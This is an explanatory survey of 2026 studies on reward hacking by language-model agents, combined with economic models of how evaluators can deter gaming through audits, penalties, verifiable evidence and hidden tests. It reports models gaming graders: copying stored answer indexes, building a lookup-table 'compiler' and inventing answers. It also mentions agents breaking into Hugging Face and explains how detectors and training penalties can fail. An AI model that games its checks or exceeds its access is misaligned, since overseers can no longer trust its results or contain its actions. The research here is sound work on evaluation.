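*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step computer work, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The models could make tool calls to run commands and edit files, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. Every task had an honest solution, and the loopholes were of a kind common in public benchmarks, such as a grading script stored where the model could read it. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found an index of the answers in a neighbouring folder and copied it in two calls.

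The table shows eight of the models. The harder tasks had the same loopholes but took more work to solve honestly because they had larger files, tighter limits and extra hidden checks.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Gaming on standard tasks | Gaming on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
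| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The average gaming rate across all 13 models doubled, from 4.6% on the standard tasks to 9.2% on the harder ones. Gaming also became more common when models had to complete several steps in a row, with a sharp rise at five steps. The fifth step is the first one the grader tests on hidden data, so models can't check their result.

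The large differences in the table are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on individual task types, but the stated sample sizes imply only about 70 observations per type, so a single hack would give a rate of about 1.4%.

Thaman then ran the tasks in a hardened environment, which hid the grader's files, protected the scoring code, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. Gaming fell by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. (The 6.5% is higher than the average for the standard tasks, so this comparison probably used a different mix.) The share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Models that could no longer use the exploits mostly did the work instead, which suggests that many of them had never needed to game.

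Other tests found higher rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in 21 text games, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the rules. Twelve models each played every game in five sessions of three rounds. On average, they used an exploit in 17.2% of sessions, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. But just opening the solution file counted as using an exploit, and the rules didn't forbid it, so some of these cases may have been curiosity.

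In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models each attempted 38 tasks, with one session per task and instructions to reach a pass mark. They gamed the task in 105 of the 646 sessions (about 16%), and every model did so on at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved a whole research pipeline and 2.9% on more specific ones.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, with reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs, or 69%. This doesn't estimate how often models game, because the paper selected runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs and describes no random sampling. Of the 456 runs, 383 came from checks by the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. Another 55 came from SkillsBench, a collection of 23,648 runs, and 48 of those 55 were hacks. If the rest of that collection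 contained no hacks, its rate would be 0.2%, but the paper doesn't say whether it did. The 456 runs also include deliberately elicited exploits, and failed attempts count as hacks.

One of these rates counts steps and chains, another counts sessions, and another counts hand-picked runs. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and declined to combine results from incompatible tests because of such differences. Still, in the tests that didn't select for hacks, models that could exploit a loophole usually didn't.

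The models also gamed when it gained them nothing. In roughly a fifth of the exploits that Zheng and colleagues examined, the model relied on a weakness the grader didn't have. So models don't calculate exactly what gaming will gain them, as the players in Hardt and colleagues' game do, and a low rate of gaming could have several causes.

### Did the model notice the exploit?

A model has to find a loophole before it can use it. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten consecutive rounds of the word game Wordle, with memory of the earlier ones. The models often took several rounds to first open the file with the answer, but after that they nearly always opened it again. Gaming was also less common when the exploit was harder to reach. We would expect both results if discovery was the main obstacle.

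Discovery may also explain part of Thaman's results. Harder tasks take more steps, and a model that spends longer looking through folders is more likely to come across the answers. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the first attempt to game typically came 60% of the way through, after much legitimate work.

But models sometimes hold back from gaming even when the exploit is obvious. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings in which gaming takes little skill. In one, the prompt tells the model which wrong answer the grader will reward most. In another, the model is short of its sales quota and can reach it by recording an invalid sale. All the leading models gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 gamed most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 gamed least often.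 Yet in most settings at least one model rarely gamed, which is hard to explain as a failure to notice the exploit.

Beigi and colleagues found a similar case among smaller models. Of the instruction-tuned models they compared, Llama 3 8B Instruct was the best at explaining how to fool the grader, but it hacked the least. They suggest its safety training partly suppressed the hacking, though it still hacked 48% of the time.

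A model can also behave well because it misunderstands the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of small grid worlds from earlier safety research into text. In one, an agent should not avoid a tile that may get it switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

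### Was honest work good enough?

A model may see an exploit and still have little reason to use it. Suppose the exploit always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns it with probability h. Gaming then gains

1 − h,

plus the value of any effort it saves. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, gaming gains 0.4. If it succeeds 98% of the time, gaming gains 0.02. A more capable model finds exploits more easily, but it also succeeds honestly more often, so the gain from gaming a given task shrinks as the model improves.

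Most models gamed more when Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. In a boat-racing grid world, Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow to collect its reward repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps as the designers intended. Completing laps earned more of the visible reward, 24 points compared with 9, so the model that could work out the intended task had nothing to gain from the exploit.

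*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, which the written specification also required. Over about 2,000 runs, nearly all models did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models, as ranked by MMLU (an exam covering many subjects), did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but no model did as well on the hidden tests as on the visible ones. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

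Most of that gap reflects incomplete work rather than gaming in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built a database in which each command worked alone but two together did not, because the agent had never built the parts the commands needed to share. The study is therefore good evidence that stronger models do more of the honest work, but weaker evidence about whether they choose to game less.

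The clearest exploit in the study was a "compiler" that looked up each test program in a 2,900-line table and printed a stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts kept the table because its visible score was higher, so some of the gaming came from how outputs were selected, not just from the model that wrote them.

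Larger models can also game less than smaller ones after training on a flawed reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A better one also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third gave extra credit for keywords that seemed to describe the image. The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking.

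| Model size | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer cut gaming by 17 percentage points for the smallest model and by 6 for the largest, so a better reward helped the weakest model most. Rewarding image keywords increased gaming at every size, because a model could mention objects without checking the image for them. Larger models did not reliably game less. Under an extreme reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away a point for anything else, going from 2 to 8 billion parameters reduced gaming from 67% to 46% with the training method DAPO but made little difference with two other methods. All these models and the judge belong to one family, so other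 families may behave differently.

Ease of honest work can't fully explain why some models game and others don't, though. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the standard tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, yet o3 gamed 11.8% of the time and Opus never did. Some of o3's completed tasks were exploits, but it performed well even without them.

### An aversion to gaming as a cost

Training may have left some models with a disposition against gaming. This would be a manipulation cost in Hardt and colleagues' terms, because it would count against gaming each time the model chose an output, even though producing the output takes no effort.

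The economist Navin Kartik analysed this kind of cost in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In his model, a sender knows something that a reader wants to know, and always wants the reader's estimate of it to be higher. The sender can say anything but dislikes lying, and dislikes big lies more than small ones. If the sender didn't mind lying, the reader would learn nothing from the message. A sender who does mind still exaggerates, but the reader allows for this and learns some of the truth.

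Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A sender gains one unit for every point by which the reader's estimate rises, and loses d²/20 units by overstating by d points. Most senders overstate by about 10 points, because each further point would lose them more than it gains. A reader who knows this can subtract 10 to recover the true quality. But nobody can claim more than 100, so everyone whose true quality is above about 84 claims exactly 100, and the reader can't tell them apart. Halving the penalty for lying lowers that threshold to about 68. A modest aversion to lying therefore keeps most of the scale informative, but not the top, where a coding model ends up when it can easily pass every test.

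Whether an aversion to gaming stops a model also depends on how easy the honest work is. Suppose a model is averse enough that it games only when doing so raises its chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. It won't game a task on which honest work succeeds 98% of the time, because gaming can add at most 2 points, but it will game one on which honest work succeeds 60% of the time. This could explain why the two Claude 4.5 models never gamed Thaman's standard tasks and occasionally gamed the harder ones, although the increase for either model alone is too small to be statistically clear.

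Some evidence suggests that models' disposition to game doesn't depend on how much they stand to gain or lose. If it did, raising the stakes should produce more gaming. Roth and colleagues told models that they would be punished for losing, or that their existence depended on winning, but this made little difference. Claude and Gemini gamed less. The models may not have believed the threats, or may have taken them as a sign of a test.

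Instructions had more effect. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced gaming in every model that Roth and colleagues tried, though not to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models an alternative to gaming on impossible tasks. In one setting, a model had to complete several written tasks, but one of the files was empty, and the grader checked only that every answer had the right format. When the prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, every model except Grok 4 invented an answer in fewer than 3% of runs, and Grok 4 did so in 7%. If the models had been maximizing only the score, they would have invented answers anyway. At least some gaming seems to happen because a model has no acceptable way to report failure.

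### Does the aversion survive more training?

In Kartik's model, a sender's aversion to lying stays the same even after a lie is profitable. A language model's aversion to gaming is part of the network that reinforcement learning adjusts, so training that reinforces an exploit also weakens the aversion. The training objective doesn't lower the reward when the model acts against this aversion, so it doesn't protect the aversion unless developers add something for that purpose.

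How much damage this does should depend on how hard the tasks are for the model. Training reinforces an exploit most on tasks the model can't yet do, so an aversion to gaming could last through long training on easy tasks but wear away on hard ones.

The available comparisons mostly show more gaming after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, and Thaman measured gaming rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. But V3 learned largely from worked examples, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The gap could mean that reinforcement learning increased gaming in R1-Zero, or that worked examples reduced it in V3.

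Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each pair made up of a model before and after it was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because the training used maths and coding problems. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a flawed reward, and the gap between the visible reward and the hidden measure of good behaviour widened at every size.

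Newer commercial models show that the trend can be reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 3.9% of Thaman's standard tasks, and the later Claude 4.5 models gamed none. In Roth and colleagues' games, o3 used an exploit in 16% of sessions and the later GPT-5.4 in 8.5%. Their developers may have trained them against gaming, removed loopholes from training, or made them better at the tasks. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training for honesty. To measure that effect, someone would have to train one of two identical models to avoid gaming, put both through the same reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes, and see whether the difference lasted.

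### Will better models game less?

Greater capability may reduce how much effort gaming saves, because it makes honest work easier too. Suppose an exploit takes two tool calls and the honest solution takes eight. The exploit saves six calls, but if a better model can solve the task honestly in three, it saves only one. Even a weak aversion to gaming would then be enough to prevent it. On any fixed set of tasks, the evidence so far mostly supports this argument. Stronger models have a smaller gap on SpecBench, larger models game less in Yao and colleagues' main experiment, and the best performer in Thaman's tests was one of the two models that never gamed the standard tasks.

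A pessimist can reply that developers give better models harder tasks, on which honest success is again uncertain and loopholes may be no harder to use than before. Better models also find more loopholes. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, hacking appeared only above a certain model size. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in six models, and all six gamed more with high effort than with low, though the difference was clear for only three. The newest systems do not always show restraint either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

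The optimistic argument is stronger for work that a model can already do well, while the pessimistic argument is stronger for work at the limit of its ability. Evaluators most need reliable tests for work at that limit, because they have the most trouble judging those answers themselves. A low rate of gaming on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on these harder ones.

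## What can an evaluator do when altering outputs costs nothing?

An evaluator who can't rely on a model not to game the evaluation can still choose what the verdict depends on. Economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to do this, mostly with loan applicants, taxpayers and carmakers in mind. Each needs a substitute for the missing manipulation cost, such as a claim that some agents can't make or a risk of getting caught.

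### Evidence that only some agents can produce

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose true situation limits what they can claim. The usual example is arrival time. Someone who arrived at noon can wait outside and pretend to have arrived at one, but can't pretend to have arrived at eleven.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, apply the idea to classifiers. A person with large debts and no job usually can't pass for a wealthy one with a secure career. A classifier can use that limit even if every claim a person can make convincingly is free.

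The best rule may rely on good candidates exaggerating their ability. Suppose candidates have low, middle or high ability, each can pass for one level higher but not two, and a school wants the middle and high groups. If it accepts everyone who appears to have at least middle ability, the low group gets in too. If it accepts only those who appear to have high ability, middle candidates can exaggerate to get in, but low candidates can't exaggerate enough. No rule that makes honesty everyone's best choice does as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that when such rules can fall short in this way, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even with only two possible verdicts.

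A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, is about as close as an evaluator of AI models can get to evidence that nobody can fake. A model can write any text, but the checker accepts only a valid proof, so the model can't pass without doing the task. Visible tests alone are weaker evidence, because a working compiler and a table of stored answers can both pass them.

If someone formalises a conjecture wrongly, so that it becomes trivial, a model can prove the formal statement without establishing anything about the conjecture. The model also mustn't be able to edit the statement or the checker, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The 87.7% drop in gaming in Thaman's hardened environment suggests that protecting the grader helps with other kinds of task too. But nobody can write a complete formal statement of what makes a good essay or a sound business plan,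 so most work will never have a checker as strict as a proof checker.

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) extends Green and Laffont's approach to imperfect tests, which each type of agent passes with a certain probability. It assumes that anyone can fail on purpose. Only a good pianist can play well, but any pianist can play badly, so a test can prove ability but not its absence. This matters when failing earns the better verdict. For example, if a developer may release a model only if it can't break into a test network, a model that can break in could still be released by failing on purpose.

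### Giving less weight to what is easy to change

If an evaluator has no unfakeable evidence, it can still rely less on the features that are easiest to fake. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show how much less. In their model an agent has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ, and the evaluator sees

x = η + m·w·γ.

Here w is the weight the evaluator gives to x when estimating quality, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. Agents game more when x has more weight. Gaming does damage because agents differ in gaming ability, γ. If everyone had the same γ, every x would rise by the same amount, and the evaluator could subtract it.

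Suppose quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The average squared error of the estimate is then

(1 − w)² + m²w⁴.

The first term is the error from underusing the data, and the second is the error from gaming. When m = 1, an evaluator who doesn't expect gaming uses a weight of 1 and gets an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring x. An evaluator who keeps refitting the weight to the latest data settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

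A weight of 0.68 is best for the current data, so lowering it slightly does almost no direct harm. It also gives agents less reason to game, which makes the data more informative. The gain from each further reduction exceeds the harm until the weight reaches 0.59. The evaluator has to commit to that weight, because agents who expect it will game less, and a new regression on their data would then give 0.74.

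The table gives the best weight for other values of m.

| Ease of manipulation, m | Best weight | Error, compared with ignoring the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 95% |

As a feature becomes easier to manipulate, the best weight to give it approaches zero and it becomes almost useless. Reducing weights therefore helps only if the evaluator has other features that are harder to change, and knows which ones they are.

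*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured the costs of manipulation in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The researchers built a phone app and paid some participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to manipulate than how much the length varied. The researchers then offered people money if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. When participants knew the app's rule, the predictions of standard methods got 23% worse on average, while those of a method that accounted for the measured costs got only about 8% worse.

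An evaluator of AI models could run a similar experiment by asking a model to raise each part of its score without doing better work. The length and tone of an answer would probably be very easy to change, but results on inputs the model hasn't seen might not be.

### Tests that allow for falsification

Some carmakers have installed software that lowers a car's emissions only during tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask what test a regulator should use when makers can secretly falsify what it measures. The best test sets a stricter standard than the one the regulator wants cars to meet. Makers whose cars meet the regulator's real standard but not the stricter one then falsify their results to pass. If falsifying is fairly cheap, the test also gives some noncompliant cars a small chance of approval, so that their makers have less reason to falsify.

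In the paper's illustration, a car's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 2, and cars at 0 or above comply. The regulator's payoff from each car it approves equals the car's quality. Approval is worth 1 to the maker, and faking an improvement of d costs the maker γ·d/(1 + d). The table applies the paper's formulas to this case. Its last column compares the regulator's payoff with what it would get if it knew every car's true quality.

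| Cost level, γ | Approval chance if compliant | Approval chance just below 0 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 13% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When falsifying costs little, the regulator has to reject most compliant cars, because a higher chance of approval would tempt the makers of very dirty cars to falsify too. When falsifying costs nothing, the regulator learns nothing from the test and rejects every car, because the average car in this example doesn't comply.

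The regulator does much better if it can detect how much a maker falsifies, even without knowing which cars. Perez-Richet and Skreta describe a test with three results, here called clean, unclear and dirty. Suppose a maker has 30 compliant cars and 70 noncompliant ones, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a compliant car and loses 1 from approving a noncompliant one. The test rates 20 compliant cars clean, 10 compliant and 10 noncompliant cars unclear, and the other 60 noncompliant cars dirty. Half of the unclear cars comply, so the regulator is just willing to approve them, and the maker gets 40 approvals.

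If the maker disguises any noncompliant cars, most cars with unclear results will be noncompliant, so the regulator rejects them all. Two thirds of the disguised cars test clean, so disguising 30 adds 20 clean results and gives the maker 40 approvals, the same number it got honestly. If it disguised more than 30, the regulator would reject the clean group too. The maker therefore gains nothing by falsifying, even though it is free. The regulator's net gain is 20, two thirds of the 30 it would get with perfect information.

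With only two kinds of car, and makers who can only make cars look cleaner, the best such test gives the regulator at least half of the full gain, even when falsification costs the makers nothing. A regulator who could commit to rejecting everything whenever it detected falsification would get all of it. An evaluator of AI models would likewise need to know how often a model games its tests, which the evaluator could estimate by closely examining a random sample of the model's work.

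### How large must a penalty be?

Close examination of a sample is an audit, and an audit can also deter gaming directly. Suppose gaming gains 1 and the evaluator catches it with probability q. A caught agent loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, gaming then earns

(1 − q) − q·F,

which is negative only if F is larger than (1 − q)/q. If the evaluator catches 5% of cases, the penalty must exceed 0.95/0.05, or 19 times the gain. At 50% it must exceed 1, and at 1% it must exceed 99.

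*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) uses the same payoffs for applicants for social services who can lie about themselves for free. Without audits, a fixed scoring rule can keep everyone honest only if it ignores what applicants say about themselves. With a limited number of audits and a fixed cutoff, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports, meaning those where the applicant could have gained by lying, at the same rate. If the rates were uneven, some lies would be safer than others, and applicants could freely switch to those. Ten audits spread over 200 suspicious reports give the 5% rate in the example. But it can be very hard to work out which reports are suspicious, or whether the available audits are enough to make everyone honest.

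Uniform auditing makes sense for AI models too, since a model blocked from one loophole may move to another, as Beigi and colleagues' model did. To audit this way, the evaluator has to know which loopholes exist.

How much deterrence an agent needs also depends on what it could achieve honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake their income for 0.3 or misreport their assets for 0.2. Getting caught leaves them 2 worse off than getting the loan. At a 5% detection rate, misreporting assets costs 0.3 in total, including an expected loss of 0.1 from getting caught, so the applicant does that. At 40%, the expected loss alone is 0.8, so earning the credential is the better choice. If faking were free, a 30% detection rate would be enough, because the expected loss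 would equal the cost of the credential.

The same reasoning applies to a model that would succeed honestly with probability h. It gives up only 1 − h by not gaming, so gaming doesn't pay if

q·(1 + F) > 1 − h.

If the detection rate is 5% and the model succeeds honestly 60% of the time, the penalty must exceed 7 times the reward for success to deter gaming. If the model succeeds honestly 98% of the time, losing the gain is enough to deter it. A penalty of 19 times the reward is necessary only for tasks the model can't do honestly at all.

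Audits also let an evaluator keep using a feature that is informative but easy to fake, instead of reducing its weight to almost nothing. But auditors sometimes accuse honest agents. If an honest success earns 1, the penalty is 19, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest successes, the average reward for an honest success falls to 0.8. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best amount of auditing is the least that deters gaming. They also show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more checks.

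### Penalising a model

A penalty deters gaming only if it affects the choices of the agent doing the gaming. During training, developers can give negative reward for an exploit they catch, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. A finished model loses nothing by failing an audit unless training has given it a preference about the result. An evaluator can still refuse to approve the model, which gives the developer a reason to train the gaming out.

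The range of training rewards is often too narrow for the penalty the condition requires. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, as in DAPO, giving a caught exploit −1 treats it no worse than an honest mistake. On a task the model can't do, gaming then has a higher expected reward than answering honestly at any detection rate below 100%. If wrong answers earn 0 and caught exploits earn −1, the evaluator has to catch more than half of exploits to make gaming the worse option.

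Using a much larger penalty may not work either, because GRPO rescales it when dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight of 16 attempts at an impossible task use an exploit, the other eight fail honestly, and the detector has a 5% chance of catching each exploit. About two thirds of such groups will contain no caught exploits, and in those groups each exploit scores 1 and each honest failure scores −1. In the remaining groups, a large penalty increases the standard deviation, which limits how negative a caught exploit's score can be. Averaged over all groups, GRPO would still make the exploit more common, however large the penalty. A training method that skips this division avoids the problem.

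Detection also has to remain effective as the model changes. If the detection rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, the penalty must rise from 19 to 39 to still deter gaming. Training against a detector can itself lower the rate, since it reinforces the exploits that the detector misses.

### Hidden and changing tests

An evaluator can also hide the test until the model is finished. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues treat the company that trains the model as the strategic party. The company knows how the evaluator will choose tasks, decides what to train for, and then receives a score. The evaluator cares about every task that matters to society but has only some of them to test with. If it publishes a fixed list, the company can train for that list and neglect the rest.

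Suppose the evaluator instead draws a single task at random after training. The company does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by at most

4B · TV(μ, π),

where μ describes how much each task matters and π is the company's belief about how likely each one is to appear. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on a task. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the company's belief misplaces 5% of the probability, the shortfall is at most 0.2. Once it misplaces 25%, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

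The evaluator's list of tasks doesn't appear in this bound. A company that overestimates what the evaluator can test will train for tasks the evaluator doesn't have, but only while it remains mistaken.

A score based on one task is very noisy. Drawing k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also shows the company more of what the evaluator tests. After t rounds, the bound on the shortfall is

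4B · kt/(kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and scores from 0 to 1, this bound stops being useful once the company has seen about 133 tasks. That takes 133 rounds at one task per round, but only five rounds at 32. The actual shortfall may be much smaller. The evaluator can also reduce it by looking for neglected tasks, for instance in users' complaints, and adding them to the test.

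Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills from the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions. A simulated company divided a fixed budget among these skills, but the evaluator's questions used only four of them. When the evaluator published its questions, the company had no reason to invest in the other four skills. When the evaluator drew a question at random, a company that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample questions came close to the best possible result.

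The researchers then simulated 200 rounds of testing. Without new kinds of question, the shortfall kept growing, and faster when the evaluator revealed more questions per round. With regular corrections, it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many questions and rarely correcting the selection, which the researchers describe as the default for many benchmarks. The simulation involved no real companies, so it shows what follows from the theory's assumptions but is not evidence of how developers behave.

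Frequently changing a test also takes a lot of work. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, and they can leak like any other secret rule.

In Truong and colleagues' game, training for a task always makes the model better at it, so the only way to game the evaluation is to specialise too narrowly. Hidden tests also work against a program that stores the answers to visible tests, because it has no stored answers for the hidden ones. They do little against a flaw in the grading program, because a model that can make any test pass doesn't need to know which tests it will face.
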